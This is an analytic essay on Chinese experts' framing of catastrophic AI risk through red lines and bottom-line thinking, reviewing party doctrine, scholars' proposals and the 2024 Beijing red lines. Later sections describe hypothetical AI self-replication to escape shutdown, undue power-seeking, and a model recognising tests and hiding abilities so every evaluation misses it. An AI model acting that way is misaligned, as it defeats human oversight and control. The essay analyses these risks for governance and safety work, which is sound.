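# Red lines and bottom-line thinking in Chinese experts' accounts of catastrophic AI risk

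## Red lines, bottom lines and extinction probabilities

Chinese scientists, scholars and officials repeatedly write about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) in terms of red lines and bottom-line thinking. A red line is a behaviour, capability or outcome that people declare unacceptable in advance, whatever its benefits. A bottom line (*dixian* in Chinese) is the minimum condition that people must preserve, such as national security or human control. Bottom-line thinking (*dixian siwei*) is the Chinese Communist Party's method of preparing for the worst case while working for the best result. English-language debate about the same dangers often centres on p(doom), a common name for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, but few Chinese experts publish an estimate of it.

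Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large and hard-to-reverse harm, and existential risk is the part of it that threatens humanity's survival or future. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, puts the two in one category and lists what they mainly involve: loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. This definition lends itself to red lines, because deception and self-replication are things a system does that a rule could forbid.

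### One danger in three forms

Autonomous replication is when an AI system makes a working copy of itself without human approval or help. It worries people because switching off one machine doesn't stop a copy running on another. Enough copies in places nobody can find would amount to loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct, correct or stop the system.

A forecaster can estimate the probability of this scenario by breaking it into steps. Suppose she gives a 50 per cent chance that AI systems become able to copy themselves by 2035, 20 per cent that one of them then does so without being told to, 20 per cent that people fail to shut the copies down, and 10 per cent that this failure ends in extinction. Multiplying the four gives 0.2 per cent. A colleague with the same evidence who doubled each figure would get 3.2 per cent, sixteen times as high. Actual estimates can be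 less detailed. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the American AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). His figure covers every route to extinction, including self-copying. Someone who accepts such an estimate can compare AI with other dangers and ask how much an expensive safeguard is worth.

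A red line can be written without estimating the probability of extinction. One example is a rule that no AI system may copy itself without human approval or help. People who put the probability of extinction at one in two and people who put it at one in a million can both accept this rule, and engineers can test a model against it. The rule still needs careful wording, because a model that copies itself in a laboratory on a tester's instructions has shown the ability without disobeying anyone. It has crossed a red line on capability but not one on behaviour.

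Prohibitions also have gaps. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026), a paper on how to draw red lines for AI, argues that case-by-case rules are weak because someone has to write a new one for every kind of dangerous output, usually after the output has appeared. The ban on self-copying has a similar weakness. If a system persuades an employee to make the copy, the ban as worded doesn't apply, yet the copy is just as hard to switch off.

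A yellow line is an early-warning level below a red line. Crossing it triggers stronger safeguards, because waiting until a model crosses the red line would be too late. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes only basic testing for models below the yellow line and more rigorous assurance for those above it. For replication, the yellow line might be the point at which a model can complete every step of copying itself except the last.

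Both kinds of line work best while the developer can still withdraw the model. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* notes that Chinese companies have increasingly promoted open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If a laboratory finds a forbidden ability after releasing such a model, it can warn people but cannot withdraw the model. An open-weight model can also replicate itself more easily, because its parameters are already on a public website and it does not have to steal them.

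Bottom-line thinking starts from what must be preserved, which in Chinese policy on advanced AI is human control. Xi Jinping, China's president and party leader, said at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. An official safety framework of 2024 had already described the worst case. It said that a future AI obtaining outside resources, replicating itself, developing self-awareness and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control, could not be ruled out, but it gave no likelihood. A planner who reasons this way assumes that a copy of the AI has already escaped and asks which data centres could cut it off, who may give the order and how to restore the systems it has touched. But almost no disaster can be ruled out, so a government cannot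 decide how much to spend on this one by this method alone.

The three forms combine easily. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and that humans keep the means to take over, roll back and shut down systems. The thresholds work like red or yellow lines, and the means of control are preparations for the worst. A person may well support a ban because of a private estimate of the odds of extinction.

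Lists of red lines include power-seeking, deception and weapons assistance as well as replication. The best-known list came out of a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024. Power-seeking means that an AI system acts to gain more influence or resources than its task warrants. Deception means that a system causes people to hold false beliefs about what it does, intends or can do. Weapons assistance means that a system gives help that makes weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to build.

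### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It calls for the world to treat the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", in the same way as nuclear war and pandemics, but it gives no probability of extinction, prohibition or plan. More than 370 experts and executives had signed by the next day, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named three signatories from China: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute is also listed as a signatory.

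The sentence describes the level of danger by comparison and gives no probability, so a signatory might privately think extinction very unlikely or close to even odds. It also rules out no specific behaviour, so a developer could build a self-copying system without contradicting it. The statement was vague for a reason. According to its preamble, experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement was meant to open up discussion. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that governments should confront threats to human existence while also dealing with immediate problems such as misuse and misinformation.

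Zeng Yi was one of the Chinese signatories of a 2023 statement that used the word "extinction", so at least in his case, a preference for red lines cannot come from reluctance to speak of the worst outcome.

### What *anquan* means

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety (against accidents) and security (against adversaries). Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, borrows a rule of thumb from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby: safety is about harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security is about harm the surroundings may do to the system. By that rule, a model that copies itself without being told to is a safety failure, while the theft of its parameters is a security failure.

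Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, thinks the overlap causes practical harm. He imagines a self-driving car whose makers claim to have a remedy for every hazard they have identified. An attacker gets past the check on software updates and changes how the car perceives the road. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may check only whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers. He proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word familiar from guarding and protection, for security. He would not change the titles of existing laws and standards.

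Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" when they put *anquan* into English. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation of a draft Chinese AI law that the translator chose case by case. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) uses "safety/security" where the context doesn't show which is meant. In September 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was committed to "holding on to the bottom line of security", in the English printed by ETV Bharat. The original word was presumably *anquan*, so "the bottom line of safety" would have been an equally fair translation, though English readers would understand it quite differently.

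The ambiguity is also political, because the adversary may be a critic of the government. In a September 2026 essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The State Administration for Market Regulation's draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, deals mainly with content that the party finds objectionable, according to the introduction to its English translation. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a March 2025 standard that lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Its author, Alex Colville, concludes that a shared vocabulary has misled Western observers who see Chinese and Western views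 on AI safety converging.

Sheehan reaches a different conclusion from a different document, the party leadership's July 2024 call for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The clause appeared near passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biological hazards, while AI-generated content was covered in a separate section. He infers that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, but says it was unclear which ones. Samm Sacks (2026), in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, a *Financial Times* column in Arabic translation, accepts that party control is central to Chinese regulation but rejects the view that China cares only about protecting the party. She points to a September 2026 risk report, linked to the internet regulator, that includes catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI. Colville and his opponents are both right about the texts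 they cite, so it is hard to tell what a Chinese call for AI *anquan* means without looking at the hazards listed under it.

### The people and institutions

Most of the Chinese experts who warn of catastrophe are scientists who hold public posts. Zeng Yi works on brain-inspired AI, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and sits on a national committee that advises on AI governance. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) listed him at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in February 2026. By November he was listed under Renmin University, as co-leader of the World Internet Conference report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge.

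Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, quote him telling a Shanghai audience in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Yao was expressing certainty about what follows from inaction, not estimating how likely extinction is. His Tsinghua colleague Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Xue chaired the science ministry's advisory body when it asked in 2021 that AI always stay under human control.

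Two others run large laboratories. Zhou Bowen, who spent over a decade at IBM in the United States, directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the most active centres of AI safety research in China. His "AI-45° Law" is that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and expects AI to match human abilities around 2045. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes both laboratories as state-backed.

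Two of the institutions belong entirely to the state. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) and issued version 3.0 of the official AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues report that CAICT and the two laboratories have tested models for dangers ranging from output that harms China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, so the testing also reflects the breadth of *anquan*.

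Concordia AI is an independent research group based in Beijing and Singapore. Yao is a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. IDAIS, which is not a Chinese institution, issued the Beijing red lines in 2024.

All of the Chinese experts speak from within the political system. Logogram cautions that experts in China generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, but have considerable leeway where the leadership has not settled on a view. Their public statements are therefore some evidence of what they think, and much stronger evidence than their omissions.

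Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, said in September 2026 that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised", Outlook India reported. Framing and priority may have little to do with each other. Why would a scientist who fears catastrophe draw up prohibitions and plan for the worst instead of stating the odds? Is that habit Chinese at all, given how many Westerners signed the Beijing list? And does it affect which dangers experts name and which they put first?

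## Bottom-line thinking in party doctrine and in Chinese writing on AI

Chinese officials applied bottom-line thinking to debt, public order and farmland well before scholars applied it to AI. The approach suits farmland fairly well because surveyors can check how much is left, but there is not yet a similar way to check how close an AI system is to escaping control.

### From 2013 to "extreme-case thinking"

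On 10 December 2013 Xi Jinping told the Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting where China's leaders set economic policy, to prepare for the bad case in everything and strive for the best result. The passage appears in the Institute of Party History and Literature's *Excerpts from Xi Jinping's Discourses on Guarding against Risks and Challenges and Responding to Emergencies* (2020). He then applied this advice, saying officials should accept slower growth than before but stop it from slipping below the bottom line. He said they should also watch local government debt, the housing market, shadow banking and "mass incidents", the official term for protests.

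Party writers trace the idea further back. Hangzhou Normal University's *Study Materials for the Party Committee's Theory Study Group* (2021) devotes a chapter to Xi's bottom-line thinking in Zhejiang, the province he led from 2002 to 2007. Kong Cuiping's *On Mao Zedong's Exploration of and Reflection on Bottom-Line Thinking* (2022) credits Mao with basing policy on the worst possibility while staying confident of the outcome. Xi has quoted the *Book of Changes* on remembering danger in times of safety. Kong's text and the Hangzhou materials were both written after the phrase had become doctrine, so they are better evidence of its authority than of its origin.

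Xi gave his fullest definition in a speech on 5 January 2018, which is also in the institute's collection. He said that a bucket with a short stave cannot be filled, but one with a hole in its base holds no water at all. Officials should therefore mend the staves and, above all, strengthen the base. They should control every kind of risk but concentrate on those that could delay or interrupt China's national rejuvenation, and he called this the "fundamental meaning" of bottom-line thinking. Xi ranked risks by their possible consequences for that goal and did not mention their likelihood. Human extinction would certainly be a priority under this definition, but so would a political upheaval that harmed nobody outside China.

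He had already given a reason for such caution in December 2015. Defending the political system at a conference on party schools, he said that China must never make a "subversive error" on a fundamental question, because nobody could undo it. People who fear losing control of AI make a similar argument, since they also expect no second chance.

The best-known occasion was a seminar at the Central Party School in Beijing that opened on 21 January 2019. The whole Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership, attended along with the heads of provinces and ministries. According to Xinhua's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, Xi discussed major risks in seven fields: politics, ideology, the economy, science and technology, society, the external environment and the party itself. He warned of "black swans", which nobody expects,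 and "gray rhinos", which people see coming and ignore. He asked for an early-warning system and faster legislation for technology, and listed AI first among six areas that needed laws, which also included gene editing and self-driving cars. He also made risk prevention a political duty of officials at every level.

English translations of the phrase differ. Beijing Review's *Safeguarding National Security* (2020) describes the seminar as a session on "worst-case scenario thinking". That translation conveys the possibility of disaster but omits the idea of a minimum that must be upheld, so an English reader may take the doctrine for ordinary contingency planning.

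On 30 May 2023 Xi paired bottom-line thinking with a second term, extreme-case thinking (*jixian siwei*), when he told the Central National Security Commission, which he chairs, to hold to both and to prepare for violent storms. The published summary of the meeting, which also included a call for better security governance of AI, did not define the new term. It seems to extend planning from a bad year or a bank failure to shocks that would threaten the system's survival. Xi had expressed the idea earlier, in September 2019, when he warned of storms that were "hard to imagine".

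### Farmland and ecological red lines

China's eleventh five-year plan, adopted in 2006, set a binding minimum of 1.8 billion mu (120 million hectares) of arable land. Wen Jiabao, then premier, called this minimum a red line in his 2007 report to the legislature and warned against mistakes over land that later generations could not correct. The central government sets the national figure and divides it among the provinces, whose governors are responsible for their share. Under the Land Administration Law, a province whose arable land shrinks must cultivate new land equal in area and quality to what it lost, by a deadline the State Council sets.

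National surveys counted about 2.03 billion mu of farmland at the end of 2009 and about 1.92 billion ten years later. China had lost more than 100 million mu without crossing the line, because a minimum does not prevent losses above it. Some local governments also replaced good fields near cities with poor ones on hillsides, which maintained the total area but lowered the quality of the land.

The ecological red lines are boundaries on a map. Since 2015 the Environmental Protection Law has required the state to draw them around areas that are ecologically important or easily damaged. Provinces draw the boundaries under national rules, and the central government reviews them. The enclosed areas cover roughly 30 per cent of China's land, and governments restrict development inside them. Under party rules of 2015, officials can be punished for serious ecological damage even after they move to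 another post.

So an authority sets each limit, officials answer for it, and inspectors can find out whether somebody has crossed it. A red line for AI would need all three. Inspectors can survey land, but they could not check compliance with a ban on deception, for example, unless researchers built a reliable test. A breach would also be harder to remedy, because a laboratory cannot recall a dangerous open-weight model the way a province can replace lost fields by ploughing new ones.

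### The method in five steps

Read together with the land rules, Xi's speeches imply a five-step procedure, though they do not set one out. A city that wants AI to manage its electricity grid, for example, would first name what it may not lose, such as power for its hospitals and water pumps. Its planners would then imagine the worst case, in which the AI sends wrong commands and the operators cannot override them. Next they would set a limit well before that point, such as barring the AI from changing the hospital supply without a human operator's approval. They would also prepare a response in case the limit fails, with manual switches, regular drills and an older control program that runs offline. The city could then use AI as widely as it likes on the rest of the grid.

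The fourth step matters because bottom-line thinking does not assume that prevention works. In October 2015 Xi asked officials to try to prevent major risks from arising, and to be able to withstand them if they did. The fifth step explains how an official can call for rapid growth and warn of disaster in the same speech. In a December 2015 speech on cyberspace, Xi described security as the guarantee of development and development as the purpose of security. On this view, a warning is a reason to add safeguards but seldom a reason to stop. The 2013 speech also set a minimum for growth, so halting the economy to protect the country would also breach a bottom line.

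Allowing growth up to a limit works when people know where the limit is. Surveyors can measure how much farmland remains above the required minimum, but nobody knows how much more capable AI systems can become before people lose control of them. Planners therefore have to guess where to set the limit, and a wrong guess becomes more dangerous with each year that AI systems grow more capable beneath it.

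Planners also have to decide which worst case to plan for, since they can always imagine a worse one. A city that prepares for a failed control program could go on to prepare for a hostile superintelligence, and then for one that has already bribed the operators. Its planners eventually stop because the next scenario seems too far-fetched, which is a rough judgement of likelihood. The doctrine leaves room for such judgements. *百个双语词汇98底线思维* (2021), a bilingual glossary entry from Xi'an International Studies University, describes a bottom-line thinker as someone who carefully calculates risks and estimates the worst situation that could occur. Bottom-line thinking therefore differs from calculating expected loss, which multiplies each harm by its probability, but it doesn't forbid experts from stating the odds.

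### Liu Yidong and Wang Yanyu on dangerous research

Liu Yidong, a scholar at the Institute for the History of Natural Sciences in Beijing, had been writing about catastrophic risks from technology since the late 1990s. He coined a term for knowledge that makes destruction possible. He argued that AI could produce such knowledge, and so threaten humanity, long before it surpassed human intelligence overall.

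His colleague Wang Yanyu summarises the rest of the theory in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Research* (2020). Liu holds that humanity is caught in four dilemmas: people keep making large mistakes, they find those mistakes hard to correct, the benefits of technology cannot make up for the damage, and ever smaller actors, including robots, can now cause that damage. He calls the second the bullet-train dilemma, presumably because such a train draws its power from many carriages and has no single engine to stop.

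In *Bottom-line Thinking and Reconsideration of Science and Technology* (2024), Liu presents bottom-line thinking as a way to decide when experts disagree and would otherwise deliberate forever. Suppose five experts advise a regulator on releasing a model that is good at virology. Three think the danger is negligible and two fear an engineered pandemic. If the regulator waits for them to agree, the developer may release the model in the meantime. A regulator who follows the bottom line asks whether the feared outcome is possible and whether society could tolerate it. If it is possible and intolerable, the limit applies even though most of the experts think the danger is negligible.

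The rule gives the most pessimistic expert something close to a veto. The model that frightens two of the five might also help to design vaccines, and the rule gives no weight to losing that benefit. Liu pairs the bottom line with the philosopher Liu Dachun's "reconsideration" of science and technology, an approach he credits with balance, openness and decisions by consensus. The two conflict, though, because the bottom line is meant to produce a decision when consensus fails.

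His case for caution also has a national side. He wants a new model of scientific development that would help build a world centre of science. In the Chinese abstract he blames the present danger on the defects of the "Western" model, which he calls the "mainstream" model in the English abstract.

In his 2020 article, Wang Yanyu criticizes the belief that science has no forbidden zones, which he says accompanies the scientific community's most basic norm, to produce something new. He cites Joseph Redmon, who created an influential image-recognition system and then left the field because of its military uses and its threat to privacy. Wang argues that most researchers will not follow Redmon and that voluntary ethics will not stop them. In 2018, about 2,400 researchers and developers signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, Russia, the United States, South Korea,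 Israel and Australia opposed formal talks on fully autonomous weapons.

He therefore asks for a "bottom-line principle" in research, which he explains as drawing red lines. When AI research could cause serious social harm, he wants policy to provide for warning the researchers, punishing them or stopping the work. The means of enforcement he proposes include fines, loss of funding and criminal prosecution.

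Wang concedes that people often cannot tell in advance whether or how a new AI technique will do harm. This is a serious problem for a ban on research, which has to come before the harm is visible. To address it, he proposes that scientists and social scientists assess risks together and publish regular forecasts. This might identify a few plainly dangerous projects, but much AI research is general-purpose, and a ban broad enough to cover the dangerous work would also cover a good deal of ordinary work.

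His case for red lines clearly rests partly on how likely he thinks the danger is. He doubts that machines will wake up and decide to rule people, and worries instead about systems that form their own goals. He writes that the arrival of such systems is a high-probability event given enough time, though he gives no number.

### Weng Chunlu's AI "Chernobyl"

The most detailed design comes from Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School who works on national security law. In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, Weng (2025) takes the Chernobyl nuclear accident as his model of an extreme AI disaster. He argues that ordinary risk management focuses on how a danger develops and on dealing with the result. In his view, it gives too little attention to who or what caused the danger, and it ends too early, because a disaster keeps doing harm after the event. He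 adds a stage at each end, so that regulators examine the system that creates the risk, how the risk develops, the result and the aftermath.

Weng's first benchmark is transparency. When an AI system misdiagnoses a patient, the fault may lie with the supplier of the data, the engineers or the hospital, and a chain of small errors may leave nobody clearly to blame. He wants independent auditors to be able to trace each decision without publishing the company's source code. He also wants systems to tell users what they are about to do and why, and developers to keep a record of each piece of data from collection to deletion.

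Weng comes closest to red lines in his second benchmark, prevention. He defines a safety threshold as the point beyond which people can no longer control the risks of a particular system. He argues that a fixed threshold is either so cautious that it blocks useful technology or too outdated to protect anyone. He would adjust the threshold continually, based on the system's internal state, its surroundings and past accidents. Developers would have to justify every change to outside reviewers, show users the current level of safety and compensate them if a change reduced the service.

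A movable limit is an unusual kind of bottom line. It can keep up with a fast-changing technology, but it also lets a developer under commercial pressure argue for raising it. Farmland policy avoids this problem because a province cannot lower the national minimum by itself. The only safeguard Weng offers is the outside review, and he does not say who would carry it out.

He wants planners to treat extreme scenarios as certain to occur, however unlikely they are. Critical systems would have a physical cut-off, like a circuit breaker, that works independently of the software. Models that can write code by themselves would count as high-risk and be audited monthly. Robot owners would pay a deposit in proportion to the greatest damage the robot could do. Any region that detected an extreme danger could freeze certain functions of similar systems worldwide until they had been assessed. Developers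 would bear lifelong responsibility for extreme failures, much as Chinese officials do for serious ecological damage.

Some of these proposals are hard to apply. By 2026 most general-purpose AI models could write code, so the high-risk category would include almost the whole industry. The worldwide freeze would need governments to trust one another's alarms, and a country could misuse it to disable a rival's systems. Treating every extreme scenario as certain also makes it impossible to prioritize them by likelihood. Weng prioritizes them by severity instead, which is why his deposits rise with a robot's destructive power.

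His third set of preventive measures, redundancy, is more practical. A city that runs on the latest algorithm should keep a simple offline version that can keep water and power running. Developers should offer at least three technically different safeguards for the same weak point, so that one flaw does not defeat them all.

Weng's last benchmark is interruption, meaning that today's AI should not pass its harms on to later generations. These harms are energy use, "ethical debt" from discrimination and lost privacy, and the erosion of human work. His remedies include energy taxes, a retraining fund paid for by companies that replace workers, and a minimum share of human teachers in kindergartens. Each may be good policy, but together they stretch the metaphor of a bottom line. Regulators get little help setting priorities from a bottom line that covers problems as different as a reactor fire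 and a shortage of human kindergarten teachers.

### Wang Yingchun's three bottom lines

In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued version 2.0 of its AI safety framework. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, explained it in a commentary on the website of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports Wang's view that the framework aims to guard the bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Wang saw the framework as a "major leap" from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

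The third item goes well beyond Xi's 2018 definition, which was about protecting China's national rejuvenation. Wang's wording lets Chinese officials treat human extinction as a proper subject of security policy, but it doesn't specify what they should do when the three items conflict. For example, researchers who publish a dangerous flaw in a widely used Chinese model might help humanity's long-term survival, but the security services might see the publication as damaging social stability.

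### Rule or formula

One way to test how much the phrase "bottom-line thinking" adds to an instruction is to delete it and see whether the meaning changes. According to Hunan Daily (2021), Xi told senior officials in January 2021 to strengthen their sense of danger, keep to bottom-line thinking and stand ready for more complex and difficult situations. The instruction would be the same without the phrase. The 2019 seminar is a mixed case, because Xi's calls for an early-warning system and new laws were real instructions, but he could have issued them under almost any slogan about risk.

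Elsewhere the phrase does mark a limit, though a political one. In December 2019 Xi told Macau's police and other disciplined services to adopt bottom-line thinking and to stop anyone who endangered national sovereignty or challenged the central government's authority. Officers would know what this forbade, but it amounts to a rule of loyalty and has little to do with controlling dangerous technology.

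The writing on AI does better on this test. Liu proposes a principle for acting without agreement, Wang Yanyu proposes research bans with penalties, and Weng proposes cut-offs, audits and deposits. Wang Yingchun's commentary, as Jiang reports it, names things to protect but sets no threshold for any of them. The two most detailed proposals, Weng's and Wang Yanyu's, also rely least on Xi's authority. Weng studies at the party's school, yet his article cites no text by Xi and draws heavily on Western writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Wang Yanyu refers to bottom lines and red lines but doesn't use the party's formula. This suggests that neither uses this language only to show loyalty, since someone doing that would normally point to its source.

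Few of these writers build or test AI systems. Weng is a student of law and policy, and Liu and Wang Yanyu work at an institute for the history of science. Wang Yingchun belongs to a major AI laboratory, but he was explaining a government framework on a government website. Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China, is the clearest example of a technical scientist. Wang Yanyu reports that Chen wants scientists to predict the risks of AI and to guard a bottom line by banning particular techniques. Even Chen's example is weak evidence of party influence, because *dixian* is an everyday Chinese word that a scientist can use without thinking of Xi. Neither Andrew Yao's 2024 warning nor Zhou Bowen's "AI-45° Law" uses the word.

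## The red lines proposed in Beijing and Zeng Yi's revision of them

The best-known red lines for AI came from computer scientists rather than party theorists, and grew out of a series of meetings that Andrew Yao helped to start. In October 2023, Yao, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Nineteen people signed the resulting statement. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research centre, contains the statement in English and Chinese.

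The signatories already wanted red lines but did not say where to draw them. If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once along with every copy, and governments would work together to keep such shutdowns possible. Before releasing a system, and also during training for the most advanced models, developers would have to satisfy regulators that it would not cross the lines.

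Shutting down every copy is a hard condition to meet, especially for open-weight models. The signatories asked for compulsory registration of powerful models, including open-source copies. That would help where the owners are honest, but nobody would register a copy that the system had made of itself. Five months later, a ban on unapproved self-copying was the first item on the Beijing list.

The Chinese version is firmer than the English one. In English, the signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk" in the coming decades, while in Chinese they believed that it *will* pose one. In English, developers "should demonstrate" safety to the regulators' satisfaction, while in Chinese they must prove it and so obtain approval. The difference between "may" and "will" is smaller than it looks, because a risk is already only a possibility. Still, the firmer Chinese wording gives little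 reason to think that the Chinese signatories were reluctant to discuss the subject.

### The Beijing meeting

The second dialogue took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace in Beijing. The hosts were the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the non-profit FAR.AI, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. On the first day the participants compared research plans and possible regulations and agreed on a statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, among them Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account, the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* describes the officials' attendance as a sign of tacit government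 support. Their enthusiasm at a private meeting was not a commitment, however, and no serving Chinese official signed the statement. The signatory closest to being one was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, counted 24 signatories. The organisers' list, in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, includes 13 people from Chinese institutions and companies, counting Fu. Yao, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and Huang Tiejun signed, as did Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Two of the Chinese signatories came from companies that build large models: Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic is on the list. The Beijing lines were a joint product with a slight Chinese majority among the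 signatories, so they cannot show by themselves that red lines are a Chinese way of thinking.

### The five lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives each red line a title and a sentence or two. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and promised to add to it. They also chose wording that leaves much to others' judgment.

**Autonomous replication or improvement.** The first red line prohibits any system that can copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. An engineer can ask a model to draft the training code for its successor, read the code and start the training herself without crossing the line. If she tells the model only to raise its score on a test, and it trains and deploys a better version of itself, the model has crossed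 the line because she never explicitly approved that method.

She might also give the model standing permission to retrain itself whenever it finds an improvement. That is explicit approval, but it could cover hundreds of later versions that nobody has examined. The word "assistance" seems to guard against this, since it requires a person to help with the work as well as approve it. It also makes the line very strict, because read literally, a model that could copy itself without help has already crossed it, even if the model never does so without approval.

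**Power-seeking.** No AI system should take actions to "unduly" increase its power and influence. Suppose a delivery company's route-planning system requests more computing time before the holidays. The task plainly warrants that increase in resources. If the system gives itself access to payroll so that managers find it harder to replace, the increase is undue. This is the only one of the five lines that forbids an action rather than having or conferring an ability, so a model that could seize power but never tries to has not crossed it.

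"Unduly" is the vaguest word on the list, because it depends on a standard of how much power an AI system should have. The line also applies only to what the system does. The delivery company could keep handing over purchasing, hiring and pricing because the system does them well, until no manager could run the business without it, and the line would not have been crossed. The Ditchley Park signatories had warned that even AI systems aligned with human intentions could disempower existing institutions, but the Beijing wording covers that danger only if the system acted to bring it about.

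**Weapons assistance.** No AI system should "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. A model would cross this line if it corrected the mistakes of a group trying to make a pathogen more contagious until the group succeeded, but not if it explained how vaccines work at the level of a school textbook.

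Most real cases depend on whom the tester chooses as the baseline when measuring the increase, since help that is trivial to a professor of virology may be decisive for a student. The two conventions forbid making and stockpiling biological and chemical weapons as well as developing them, so those two classes are well covered. For nuclear weapons, the sentence mentions only design, so a strict reader could conclude that a model is allowed to help someone produce the fissile material, which is the harder part of the job.

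**Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be able to "autonomously" carry out a cyberattack that causes "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A system that can break into a hospital group's network and lock the patient records, given only the group's name, has crossed this line. If a criminal has a model write a convincing email and does the rest himself, that misuse doesn't show that the model has crossed it. There is no set threshold for "serious" losses, and a loss that a bank would barely notice could close a small manufacturer. "Equivalent harm" presumably includes injuries to the hospital's patients, which nobody would record as a financial loss.

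Because the line concerns what a system is able to do, it applies to defenders too. A security company would like a system that can break into a bank's network so that the bank can repair the holes before a thief finds them, but the line forbids such a system whoever owns it.

**Deception.** The last red line rules out any system that can "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four. This is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of deception. A model doesn't cross the line by flattering its users or bluffing at poker. It does if it recognises a test for self-copying and deliberately fails it every time, though probably not if it does so only once in fifty attempts.

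The deception line protects the other four because people learn whether a model has crossed them mainly by testing it. Suppose a laboratory runs three tests for self-copying, each of which catches nine out of ten models that have the ability, and the tests' errors are unrelated. All three will miss a dangerous model about once in a thousand times. But if the model can detect that it is being tested and hides the ability, the errors are no longer unrelated. All three tests miss it, and their results look exactly like those of a harmless model.

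The red line on deception refers only to the "preceding" red lines, so a model that hides only its talent for deception has not crossed it as worded. A wider wording would not help much, because the laboratory would still be relying on the answers of a model that may be deceptive. The signatories offer a better solution in their list of acceptable evidence, which includes quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as well as experiments. A proof about how a system works does not depend on the system's cooperation, though nobody yet knows how to write one for a large model.

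The deception line also contains the word "likelihood". The signatories gave no probability of extinction, but they expected designers and regulators to have some idea of how likely a particular system was to cross a line.

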